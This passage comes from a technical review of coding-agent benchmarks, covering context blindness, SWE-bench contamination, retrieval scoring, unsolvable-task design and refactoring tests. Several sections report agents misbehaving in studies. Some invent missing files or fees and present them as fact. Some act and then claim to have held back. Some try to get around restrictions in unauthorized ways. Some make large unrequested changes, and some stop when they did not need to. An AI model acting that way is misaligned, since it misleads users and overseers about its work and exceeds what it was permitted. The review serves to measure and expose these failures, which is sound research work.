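RepoMirage's changes also make the code stranger, which makes failures harder to interpret. A failure is relevant to context blindness only if it happens because a fact has moved to another file. The agent might instead fail because the names mean nothing or because it no longer recognises a project it remembers from training.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it made code unfamiliar without moving facts into other files. The researchers reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the definitions within each file and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. The new names were sensible, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. With all four changes, solve rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models,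 and renaming lowered them the most. The agents also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra actions were exploration.

RepoMirage's drops ranged from 12 to 27 points. The ranges overlap, so unfamiliarity could account for much of RepoMirage's effect. One can't subtract one result from the other, because the experiments used different models and alterations. But agents solve fewer issues and explore more even when every fact stays in its file, as they did in RepoMirage.

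A further test by Chen and colleagues helps show whether the solve rate fell because the models lost familiar cues or because the tasks became harder. They applied the same changes to issues reported after the models' release. The solve rate held up on these issues, although the agents still needed more steps. If the changes made any task harder to solve, the rate should have fallen on the new issues too, so its fall on the old ones probably reflects the loss of familiar cues. This conclusion may not apply to RepoMirage, because its near-copies and meaningless names might well make even a new issue harder.

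A model's memory of the original project can also hide context blindness in altered code. RepoMirage moves the number 30 into a JSON file without changing its value, so a model that remembers the original project can write a correct edit without opening the new file and still pass the test.

To isolate the effect of moving facts, a tester needs a third version of each repository that is as strange as the one with moved facts but keeps the needed facts in place. The tester could, for instance, rename everything in both altered versions, then move constants and reroute imports around the faulty code in the moved-facts version and around unrelated code in the third. Suppose an agent solves 66% of tasks in the original version, 57% in the third version and 50% in the version with moved facts. Strangeness then accounts for nine points of the drop and the distance of the facts from the faulty code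 for seven. Without the third version, the tester would attribute all 16 points to distance.

### What OpenAI's withdrawal means for these results

RepoMirage and much of the related work build on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark published by OpenAI. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were faulty tests and contamination, which means that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

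The audit covered 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not in the issue. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked behaviour outside the issue.

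To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks. All three gave details that they could only have learned in training. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the exact change that fixed it. Chen and colleagues also tested for contamination, by revealing each issue a piece at a time and having people check the model's answers for details it had not yet been shown. For every model they tested, more than 65% of tasks showed clear signs of memorization.

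These faults make an absolute score hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so an agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Because faulty tests lower scores and memorization raises them, a solve rate of 66.8% does not show how often the models could fix an unfamiliar bug.

Faulty tests have less effect on a paired comparison, which runs the same task with and without an alteration. If a test rejects every reasonable solution, the agent fails both versions, so the task only makes the average difference look smaller. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, RepoMirage's 17-point drop over 500 tasks would be a drop of about 20 points over the other 418.

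Contamination does not cancel out in the same way. It exaggerates the fall in performance, because memory helps more with the original than with an altered version that the model no longer recognises. The two faults can also combine. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes while working on the task. If the names had been unfamiliar, the model might not have recalled the parameter, and a comparison would have counted the resulting failure as an inability to cope with altered code.

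Moving to a newer public benchmark may only postpone the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later reported that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Dan and colleagues' repairs showed that many of those tasks had hidden requirements too.

### Scoring the search

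A tester can avoid altering the code by scoring the agent's search directly. This requires a list of the code that the task needs, called the gold context. Let G be the gold context and A the code that the agent retrieved. The two basic scores are

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent found, and precision is the share of the retrieved code that was needed. Suppose a fix in the billing service needs four files, and an agent opens six files, including three of those four. Its recall is 3/4, or 75%, and its precision is 3/6, or 50%. An agent that opened the whole repository would have perfect recall and very low precision.

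Neither score measures context blindness by itself. An agent with 75% recall still gets the refund wrong if the one file it missed was `config/billing.yaml`. As with planted facts, the agent's having read a file is also only weak evidence that it knows the file's contents.

For ContextBench, Li, Zhu and colleagues took 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories in eight programming languages and marked the code needed to solve each one, called its gold context. They chose hard tasks, favouring those with edits spread over several files, and the gold context averages four files per task. Experienced developers started from the reference fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depended on. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and five attempts to write a fix. If at least one attempt passed the tests, they considered the marked code sufficient, and a second developer removed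 anything unnecessary. If all five attempts failed, other developers marked the task again from scratch.

An issue can have more than one correct fix, and different fixes might require an agent to read different code. The team compared alternative fixes for 82 tasks and found that the gold contexts overlapped by 95% on average. The choice of fix therefore made little difference to the gold context for most of the code in those tasks, but this doesn't show that the marked code is the smallest possible set, and the paper does not claim that it is.

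The main results come from a subset of 500 tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, four models had file recall between 59% and 72%, so each missed more than a quarter of the marked files on average. Line recall was between 31% and 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best file recall and solved the most tasks (53.0%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst file recall and solved the fewest (36.4%). All four models date from 2025, so these percentages are probably out of date.

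More elaborate harnesses did not clearly help. When GPT-5 was run in five harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, the simplest, had the highest line recall, at 61%. But Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, solved the most tasks, 51.2% compared with 47.2% for mini-SWE-agent. Models with better recall tend to solve more tasks, but better recall does not guarantee this.

These scores depend on what counts as retrieved. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it had used, and recall is the share of the gold context on that list. The researchers also logged what each agent had seen. GPT-5's lists left out 18% of the gold context it had seen, and Devstral 2's left out 44%. An agent may have stopped considering the missing code, or it may have used the code without listing it. A tester should report both what the agent opened and what it said it used.

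Individual cases show more clearly how an agent misses a fact. In one, an agent fixing the Python library `requests` had to create a `CaseInsensitiveDict`. It read how the class stores and looks up items but not how it accepts initial data, so it passed data in a form the class could not handle, and 26 tests failed. A count of opened files would not have revealed this mistake, because the agent had opened the right file but had not read the part it needed.

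In another case, Django ignored a time zone setting for several kinds of database. The agent searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code and fixed the bug there. It had seen the SQLite and Oracle folders in a listing and had reproduced the bug in SQLite, but it never examined the code in either folder.

### Finding the files that a change affects

Agents often need to find the other places that a change affects, as with the time zone bug. *Agent Retrieval Bench* tests this directly. Its 427 samples come from real development work in 25 repositories. In 345 of them, the agent must find files: the tests for a change (106 samples), the source file behind a failing test (101), the other files that a reviewer's comment concerns (80), or the other files that must change because of a given edit (58). The other 82 samples have no files to find.

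One of the 58 comes from clap, a library for reading command-line options. The given edit lets the parser accept several default values where it used to accept one. The files to find are `arg.rs`, which declares options, and `default_vals.rs`, which tests default values. These answers come from what the developers changed, and the query doesn't name either file. The agent in the billing service has a similar task, because it has written a new refund function and must work out which modules depend on it.

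Most of the benchmark's results are for search methods that produce a ranked list of files, without an agent. On the 58 samples, the best method ranked files by similarity of meaning and placed 71% of the affected files in its first 20 results, compared with 50% for keyword search. For failing tests, a map of the repository's structure placed 84% of the files in its first 20 results, compared with 51% for ranking by similarity of meaning. No single method was best for every task, so an agent's finding rate will depend partly on which search tools its harness provides and how well they suit the task.

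In a pilot experiment with 45 samples, GPT-5.5 could search and read files but not edit them. It reached at least one needed file in 51% of samples, and in 73% when the researchers first gave it a few randomly chosen, irrelevant files. Its average number of tool calls also rose from 3.7 to 8.5. Each sample was run only once per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the irrelevant files can't have helped the agent work out where to look, which suggests that some of its misses came from stopping its search too early.

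An agent that opens a needed file may still miss the relevant passage. Half of the needed files in this benchmark had more than 515 lines, while that passage was typically 27 lines long. The benchmark also doesn't require a fix, so it can't measure how many missed files would have led to a wrong edit.

### Altered, mined and planted tasks

Testers mine tasks like those in ContextBench and *Agent Retrieval Bench* from a project's history and add labels. The table compares these mined tasks with altered tasks and with tasks built around a planted fact.

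| | Altered | Mined | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real issues, but names and imports that few projects would use | Real issues in real code | Real or invented code with an invented fact |
| Control | The tester knows what moved, but not what the model remembers | People judge what the task needs, and the model may remember it | The tester knows the fact, its place and the chance of guessing it |
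| Cost | Hard to program, then cheap for each further task | Expert time for each task | Little labelling, but somebody must check each trail |
| Most useful for | Comparing one task with its facts near and far | Seeing where real searches go wrong | Measuring how often an agent finds a fact |

Marking one ContextBench task took an expert about 40 minutes on average, so a single pass over all 1,136 tasks would take roughly 760 hours, not counting any second opinion. RepoMirage's programs can alter a new task without such labelling, but they work only on Python, a limit the researchers attribute to the engineering effort required.

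A tester can also change a fact instead of just moving it. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) used a language model to rename variables and change constants and inputs in existing test code. It kept a variant only if the code ran, its new expected results were correct, and it still called the library's functions in the same order. An answer remembered from the original code is likely to be wrong for these variants, whereas in RepoMirage it is still correct.

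The same idea would give testers some of the control of a planted fact while using a real repository. Suppose a public payments library retries a failed charge three times, and a mined task requires a new function that follows the same limit. The tester changes the limit to seven, moves it to a configuration file that the existing code already reads, and updates the tests. An agent that writes three has probably relied on memory or convention, while one that writes seven or loads the setting has almost certainly found the new limit. The tester still has to check for leaks and faulty tests, as with a planted fact.

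## What should a test expect when the missing information cannot be found?

In all the tasks described so far, the agent can find the missing fact, but sometimes the fact isn't anywhere it can reach. For example, the finance team may have agreed the billing service's handling fee in a meeting and never written it down. An agent that doesn't know the fee hasn't shown context blindness, because no search would find it. It can ask the user, report that it is blocked, or state an assumption and continue. It should fail the test if it makes up a fee and presents the work as finished.

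An agent that never opened `config/billing.yaml` and an agent that opened it and found no fee may both write a fee of 100 cents, so the tester may not be able to tell them apart from the finished code. The tester therefore has to search the files and commit history before the run, as with a planted fact, to confirm that the missing fact cannot be found.

The repository still needs a sign that something is missing, or the agent has no reason to ask. One simple way to provide it is to keep the comment in `invoices` that points to `config/billing.yaml`, but leave the fee blank in that file.

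### When to ask, stop or assume

A test should expect the agent to ask when somebody can answer during the task and a wrong guess would do more harm than the delay. The agent has to ask before taking the action that depends on the answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement and only then told the user.

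An agent should report a blockage when nobody can supply the missing fact and the work is useless without it. It should still finish whatever doesn't depend on that fact. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts obstacles in repair tasks by what the agent can still do. If the file system is read-only, the agent should check for a permitted way to recover and then report what help it needs. If only the tests are unreadable, it should write the fix, keep it and say that it is unverified. If a command fails once, it should try again.

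A marked assumption is acceptable when a wrong value is easy to change and does little harm before somebody corrects it. The agent should state the assumption in its final message and beside the value in the code. A guessed timeout for a report page might qualify, but a guessed handling fee does not, because the service would pay out wrong refunds until someone noticed. The agent can avoid guessing the fee by writing a function that loads it from the configuration file and raises an error if the entry is blank. A test should accept this, provided the agent tells the user to fill in the entry.

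The tester should set these rules before the first run and state in the prompt whether anyone will answer questions. Otherwise, an agent could reasonably either wait for a reply or assume that none will come.

### What agents did when every fact was missing

In the secret-integer experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues also deleted the eight files that held the integers, which made a correct edit impossible. They sorted each trial into one of three groups based on how the agent behaved.

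| Model | Harness | Reported being blocked | Created a missing file | Carried on in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Claude Code | 8 of 8 trials | none | none |
| Fable | Claude Code | 6 of 8 trials | none | 2 trials |
| Sonnet | Claude Code | 2 of 8 trials | none | 6 trials |
| Haiku | Claude Code | 1 of 8 trials | 3 trials | 4 trials |
| GPT-5 | Codex CLI | 0 of 8 trials | none | 8 trials |

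A trial counted as blocked if the agent said in its closing message that it could not proceed, or asked there for the missing value. When agents didn't stop, they left placeholders, wrote integers with no source, or searched elsewhere in the repository. In one trial, the agent created all eight missing files, invented their contents and carried on.

An invented file can do more damage than an invented number in the code, because the next person or agent to read it may take it for the company's real configuration. An invented file can also mislead the tester. The researchers used one measure to score how many of the required files an agent had read before editing. Agents got a perfect score in trials where no fact was available, because they had read back files they had written themselves. When the researchers excluded those files, the score fell to zero.

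The last column is harder to interpret because the classification doesn't separate an agent that marks its assumption, by labeling a placeholder as a placeholder, from one that presents an invented integer as fact. GPT-5 reportedly gave a confident wrong result in every trial. A tester who wants to give credit for marked assumptions needs a fourth group.

Eight trials per model allow only coarse comparisons. At 95% confidence, Opus's true rate of reporting a blockage is at least 63% and GPT-5's is at most 37%, so those two clearly differ. Sonnet reported a blockage in two of its eight trials, which is compatible with any rate from 3% to 65%, so it can't be ranked against Fable or Haiku. In a separate series of 96 trials, Haiku reported a blockage 13.5% of the time, close to its one in eight here. Half of those 96 trials used a placeholder with a notice that somebody had withheld the value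 for a trial. The two halves produced 8 and 5 reports in 48 trials each, so the notice had no detectable effect.

The four models in Claude Code shared a harness, so the differences among them probably come from the models. GPT-5 ran in a different harness, which may account for part of its result. In six trials, GLM-5.2 in opencode also never reported being blocked, but that result is unreliable because opencode had searched the wrong folder in related runs. All of these trials removed every integer at once, and eight missing files are much easier to notice than one blank entry, so Opus's perfect record doesn't show that it would notice a blank handling fee.

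### Searches that should return nothing

*Agent Retrieval Bench* includes 82 samples that have no correct file. Fifty are real issues whose maintainers traced the cause to something outside the repository, such as another project, an external service or a user's mistake. For example, a user of the testing tool pytest reported a `SystemError` on Windows with Python 3.13.0, but the fault was in Python itself, so no file in pytest needed to change. The other 32 are wrong-repository controls, which pair an issue with a repository that cannot contain its answer.

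The researchers used these samples to test search methods, not agents. Each method returned nothing if its best match scored below a threshold. A method that looks for shared words and file paths correctly returned nothing for all 32 controls, but for only 34% of the real issues. The researchers then left out the controls and set new thresholds using the real issues. A method based on similarity of meaning returned nothing for 94% of the issues without an answer, but also for 62% of the searches that had one. All three methods did worse overall with a threshold than when they always returned files.

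These results suggest that the unsolvable version of a task should look as plausible as the solvable one. An agent can reject a request about refunds in a repository of weather data just because the subject doesn't match, so a good score on that task is weak evidence that the agent would notice a missing fee in a real billing service.

### Removing information from the request

Several benchmarks remove information from the request instead of the repository and record whether the agent asks for it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) does this with SWE-bench Verified and separately scores whether the agent detects the gap, asks a useful question, and does better work with the answer. The models it tested struggled to tell complete requests from incomplete ones.

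*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) takes some of its tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, choosing those that leading models can usually solve from the full specification. For each task, trained annotators remove or obscure three to five critical pieces of information and list them. The agent can question a simulated human, who answers only if the question directly targets an item on the list. Asking for "more details" therefore doesn't help, and the benchmark rewards an agent for working out exactly what it lacks.

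Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *AM-Bench*. They adapted 48 tasks that agents carry out with command-line and other tools, and wrote seven versions of each. One is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, instead of asking for the number of lines in a file, one version asks for a suitable summary, and another names the file without saying what to produce. They ran each of five models in each of four harnesses three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in total.

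| What was unclear or missing | Main effect compared with the complete version |
|---|---|
| Goal | Completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points |
| Context | Agents used 66,600 more tokens on average, without succeeding more often |
| Constraints | Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 |

The fall in completion isn't entirely a fault, because an agent that stopped to ask about the goal also left the task unfinished. The fall in compliance isn't entirely a fault either, because the graders applied every constraint from the complete version, including those the agent had never seen and couldn't be expected to obey. The constraint result does show that agents rarely stop when a restriction is missing. An agent can still do the work without knowing what is prohibited, but it has nothing definite to produce when the goal is missing.

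Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. For each run they calculated

J′ = (1 − C) J + C F

where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it did not, C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 if it did not, and F is the same system's success rate on the complete version of the task. Suppose agents ask in 40% of runs and none of those runs succeeds, while 20% of all runs succeed without a question. If F is 80%, the estimated success rate with answers is 20% + 40% × 80%, or 52%. This assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. By this estimate, clarification would rescue much of the unfinished work but leave most of the broken constraints.

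### Pairing a solvable and an unsolvable version

If a test contains only unsolvable tasks, it rewards an agent for giving up. A tester can prevent this by pairing each task with a solvable version that differs in one respect. In the billing service, both versions have the same request, the same comment in `invoices` and the same way to ask a question, but `config/billing.yaml` sets the fee at 137 cents in the solvable version and leaves it blank in the unsolvable one. If an agent produces 137 in the unsolvable version, the value has leaked.

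Two rates measure how well the agent judges when to stop. The correct-stop rate is the share of unsolvable runs in which it asks or reports the gap. The needless-stop rate is the share of solvable runs in which it does the same. The agent passes a pair only if it completes the solvable version and stops on the unsolvable one.

| Agent | Correct stops | Needless stops | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
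| Always asks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Never asks, and finds every available fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks at random half the time, and otherwise finds every available fact | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Usually searches, and usually asks if it finds nothing | 75% | 10% | About 53% |

An agent that always asks passes every unsolvable task and fails every solvable one. An agent that carries on with probability *p* regardless of the task passes both tasks in a pair with probability at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

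The last row assumes 40 runs of each version. In the solvable version, the agent deducts the right fee in 28 runs, asks for it in 4 and invents one in 8. In the unsolvable version, it stops in 30 runs and invents a fee in 10. If the results of the two versions are independent, the pass rate for pairs is 70% × 75%, or about 53%. Only the 8 invented fees in the solvable version are blind edits. In the 4 runs where the agent asked needlessly, it also failed to find the fee, but it didn't edit without it, and the user can point it to the right file.

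Liu and colleagues used this paired design for 263 tasks in simulated environments with tools for email, files, bank transfers and the like. The tasks extend well beyond coding. Each unsolvable version changed one element of the request, the environment or the tools. Across 17 models, agents succeeded on an average of 80.6% of the solvable versions and stopped correctly on 59.1% of the unsolvable ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. But Gemini succeeded on 90.5% of the solvable versions and stopped correctly on 65.4% of the unsolvable ones, while the figures for Opus were 76.5% and 79.0%. A tester should therefore publish the separate rates for solvable and unsolvable versions as well as the score for pairs.

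The failures on the unsolvable half also varied in seriousness. In 17.8% of those runs the agent took no harmful action but never explained that it had stopped, and in 19.7% it went ahead. In another 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back, so a tester who read only the final message would have counted those runs as correct stops. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output.

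### Checking that the agent looked first

An agent can stop correctly by luck. If it asks for the handling fee before opening any file, it will be right in the unsolvable version without having checked whether the fee is missing. This habit shows up in the needless-stop rate over many runs, but it can also be visible in the trajectory of a single run.

Chen and colleagues define in advance what an agent must observe before it has enough evidence to stop. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as source files the agent cannot edit. For that fault, the agent has enough evidence once the system has refused an edit and the agent has either checked who owns the file or failed to change its permissions. A similar rule for the billing service could require the agent to open `config/billing.yaml`, see the blank entry and search the repository once for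 "fee". Under this rule, stopping earlier would be premature and a long series of further searches would be wasted effort.

When only outside help could fix a fault, agents running on eight models gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. In some runs, agents also tried to get around the restriction in unauthorized ways, always after they had gathered enough evidence. These faults block an action rather than hide a fact, so the figures may not apply to a missing fee.

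### Permission to stop

The agents in that experiment could already end a run by declaring their work unverified. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions for using it, the share of these runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool also caused some needless stops. In ten runs with a temporary fault, agents handed over the task without a fix, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls.

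A sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that were no longer in the code, so the right response was to change nothing. Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. When the prompt told them to check that the bug was still present and to change nothing if it was not, the rates rose to 80.5% and 88.5%, and the agents remained as able to fix real bugs. A prompt about reproducing the bug made almost no difference to Sonnet's rate and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's to 47.5%. Permission to do nothing therefore seems to have mattered more than the check. Both versions of a paired test need the same wording about stopping, or the comparison will measure the effect of that wording.

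A test should score the agent's report separately, because somebody has to act on it. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 of the handover reports. Almost all named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. In the billing service, a helpful agent would report that the fee entry is blank, ask for the amount, and list which of the eight modules already use the new refund function.

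## What do multi-file refactoring tasks show about agents?

The tests described so far require the agent to find a fact, such as a fee or the location of a bug. A multi-file refactor, which restructures code without changing what the program does, also requires the agent to make one change everywhere it is needed. The billing task is an example if all eight modules already calculate refunds correctly in their own way and the agent replaces those calculations with one shared function.

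Refactoring suits long tests of coding agents. It must keep the code's behaviour the same, so the project's existing tests can check the result. A single change can require edits to hundreds of files, because each call site (a line that uses a function) must match the function's new name or inputs. After a rename, a search for the old name will find any call sites the agent missed.

### Checking each file separately

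*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 hand-written refactoring tasks for nine popular Python repositories. The reference solutions change 4.3 files on average and up to 31. The researchers confirmed that GPT-4o could make each of the main edits when given the file and a summary of the change, so the difficulty lies mostly in finding the edits and combining them.

Each task has its own tests, 6.5 on average, which check the structure of the code in particular files. One task in Scrapy, a library for collecting data from websites, is to put the inputs of the function `gunzip` into a new class, `GunzipParams`, and update every call. Separate tests check for the class, the function's new inputs, and the import and the call in `sitemap.py`, so a failed test shows which part of the refactor is missing.

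Such tests are easy to get slightly wrong. The published test for the call in `sitemap.py` accepts `gunzip(data)` whatever `data` contains, but rejects the correct call `gunzip(GunzipParams(body))`. The tests also never run the program, so they can't show that its behaviour stayed the same.

Every task comes with three instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4 solved the tasks in a harness called SWE-agent.

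| Instruction | Average length | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy: a vague request, as a hurried user might write it | 16 words | 12% |
| Base: a short but complete description | 21 words | 18% or 22% (the paper gives both) |
| Descriptive: a longer description that names the files to edit | 69 words | 27% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35% of tasks with the descriptive instruction, and a human developer with five minutes per task solved 87% with the base one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are only of historical interest. The comparison between instructions is still useful because naming the files works much like a supplied-fact control. Naming them helped, so some failures probably came from not knowing where to edit, but agents still failed most tasks. In about 44% of the tests that checked for a change, the agent had not edited the file even though the instruction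 named it.

Gautam and colleagues identified two other ways agents failed. One came from the harness, which rejected any edit that left an error in the code. Renaming a function breaks the program until its callers are changed too, so the agent sometimes needed to make an edit that the harness would reject. The other was a loss of focus. Each rejected edit added about 1,466 tokens of code and error messages to the prompt, and some agents stopped after dealing with the error, leaving the refactor unfinished. This resembles instruction drift, but nobody scored whether the agent had followed a particular instruction earlier. GPT-4 assigned 58% of the failed runs to one of the three failure modes, and a human reviewer agreed with about 74% of its classifications, so the categories are only a rough guide.

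The researchers then added a list of the agent's edits to each step, with entries such as `Edited helpers.py at lines 514:514`. The solve rate rose by an average of 43.9% in relative terms across the three instructions, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 29%. SWE-agent showed the model only its last five results, so the list restored information that the harness had removed. The gain suggests that agents failed partly because they could no longer see what they had done. The gain may be smaller in a harness that keeps the whole history.

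None of the agents tested before this change solved a task that needed edits to more than six files. A success rate that falls with the size of the task is not evidence of drift, because an agent whose accuracy stayed constant would also fail more often on larger tasks. If an agent updated each file correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 89% of refactors with 4 files, 72% with 11 and only 6% with 92. Real errors are not independent, since one search can find every call site or miss a whole group of them, but the success rate would still fall without drift.

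### Refactors of ten files or more

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 tasks taken from real changes to 70 repositories in seven programming languages. The reference solutions change 11.5 source files on average, and 30% of the tasks involve more than ten files. The largest task, in NASA's F Prime flight software, involves 244 files, including tests. The researchers rewrote every task description and removed tests that were too narrow or too broad, the faults OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified.

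| Model | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | Solved in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% |

GPT-5.2 ranked first of the six models in OpenHands, a harness with more tools, but fifth in mini-SWE-agent. It averaged 115 steps per task in OpenHands and 25 in mini-SWE-agent, so it may have been stopping too early in the simpler harness. Newer models have come out since, so the scores are probably out of date.

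Shi and colleagues conclude that incomplete refactoring is the main failure. They report that agents often found and edited the central files correctly but left out other call sites, configuration files and test data. They also found that about 90% of the solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 changed 10 files or fewer, while the same share of the reference solutions changed up to 20. There was little difference for changes of up to about five files.

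The paper says that failed runs change fewer files than the reference solution, but the published comparison includes successful runs too. It also doesn't show that leaving files unchanged caused the failures. A reference solution may update documentation, for example, which no test would check. The researchers' reading of individual runs is better evidence for their conclusion than the file counts alone.

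Failed runs were also longer than successful ones, so the agents had not all given up early. Some repeatedly made edits, saw tests fail and undid the edits without reaching any new files. Long runs don't necessarily cause failure, though, because difficult tasks are likely to take longer and fail more often.

Many of the tasks are not pure refactors. A language model labelled 43.5% of them as including new features and 41.2% as including bug fixes. In one, the agent has to change a diagram tool so that it schedules work by the hour instead of by the day. An agent could update every call site in that task and still fail because its new scheduling code is wrong.

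### When the instruction leaves out the plan

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry out a large refactor and whether they could choose one. Its 100 tasks come from real refactors in six languages that changed an average of 91.5 files. One track gives the agent a detailed description of about 1,900 characters, while the other names only an area to improve, in 38 characters on average.

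The researchers check each solution with the project's tests and with about 81 rules that search the code for patterns. An additive rule looks for a pattern that the refactor should introduce, while a reductive rule looks for one that it should remove. The score is

A = PASS × (rules satisfied / all rules)

where PASS is 1 if the project's tests do no worse than before, allowing for tests that give varying results, and 0 otherwise.

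Only the reductive rules reliably detect unfinished work. An additive rule passes if it finds one match anywhere in the repository, while a reductive rule fails if any match remains. In the billing service, an additive rule that looks for a call to the new refund function would pass once the agent had converted one module. A reductive rule that looks for the old calculation would fail until the agent had converted all eight.

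| Model, with detailed instructions | Rules satisfied | Runs that kept the tests working | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43.0% | 32.1% |

All three models made most of the requested changes, but the two weaker ones broke the program in more than half of their runs. In the cases the researchers examined, GPT-5.2 edited each place individually, while Sonnet 4.5 replaced text across the repository without checking each match. GPT-5.2's more thorough approach also cost more. It reached the $11 spending limit in 14 tasks, compared with 3 for Sonnet 4.5, so some of both models' refactors may be incomplete only because the money ran out.

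When the agent was given only an area to improve, GPT-5.2's score fell to 7.9%, which was still the highest of any model. The score rose to 15.1% when the agent wrote a plan first, and to 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge with access to the human developers' refactor picked the closest one.

These low scores measure agreement with one team's design choice, so they are not evidence of context blindness. The agent could not have looked up that choice, and a different refactor might have been just as good. Some solutions were still poor by any standard. Agents corrected a misspelled class name but ignored the wider problem, or added a small file to keep an old name working and avoid updating hundreds of imports.

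### Changes that nobody requested

Agents can also change too much. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was given an issue to remove three lines of unused code and produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files. In another case, an agent that only had to lengthen a timeout added so much defensive code that the developers told it to keep its changes to a minimum.

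To find out how common this is, the researchers examined 3,691 solutions to 128 Java issues, none of which was primarily a refactoring request. The solutions came from 12 models in three harnesses. A refactoring detector found refactoring in 21.4% of the agents' solutions and 36.7% of the human developers' solutions. The agents also refactored less, averaging 0.66 operations per solution compared with 1.75 for the developers. Cases like the 16,881 lines are therefore not typical. Programmers often tidy code while they fix it, so a tester should not treat every extra refactor as a mistake.

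Thillen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In their detailed track, about half of the lines that the three models in the table changed matched the task's rules, close to the 48.5% for the human developers. Agents with clear instructions made roughly the same proportion of changes outside those rules as people did.

Unrequested refactoring may still do harm. After adjusting for the task, the agent and the size of the change, Tian and colleagues found that the odds of the code compiling were 0.42 times as high when agents did it. If half of the solutions would otherwise compile, only about 30% would with such refactoring. They found no clear link with whether the agent resolved the issue. The compilation result is a correlation, so agents may have refactored more when they were already struggling with the task.

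One failed solution shows how a change can be both excessive and incomplete. The agent had to let a Java class update an existing value. The correct solutions added a second version of the method `deserialize` with an extra input. The agent instead added the input to the existing version, which other code needed unchanged, so the program no longer compiled.

The researchers also had two language models judge whether each refactor was necessary and safe. Among solutions that contained refactors, DeepSeek-V3.2 found at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactor in 71% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, or about 15% and 11% of all solutions. The result therefore depends considerably on which model is the judge. The same models then removed or repaired the faulty refactors in solutions that had not resolved their issues. The share of these solutions that compiled rose from 19% to 47% with Gemini and from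 20% to 30% with DeepSeek. This is some evidence that the refactors had caused harm, although the models may also have corrected other errors.

### Agents that extend their own code

In the tasks above, the agent starts with code written by people. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents write a program from scratch and extend it as the requirements grow. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text, then extends it to support more languages, search by code structure and correct what it finds. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and has to work with it at later checkpoints.

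The researchers measured two kinds of decline in code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity has collected in a few functions. Each function *f* has a mass

m(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

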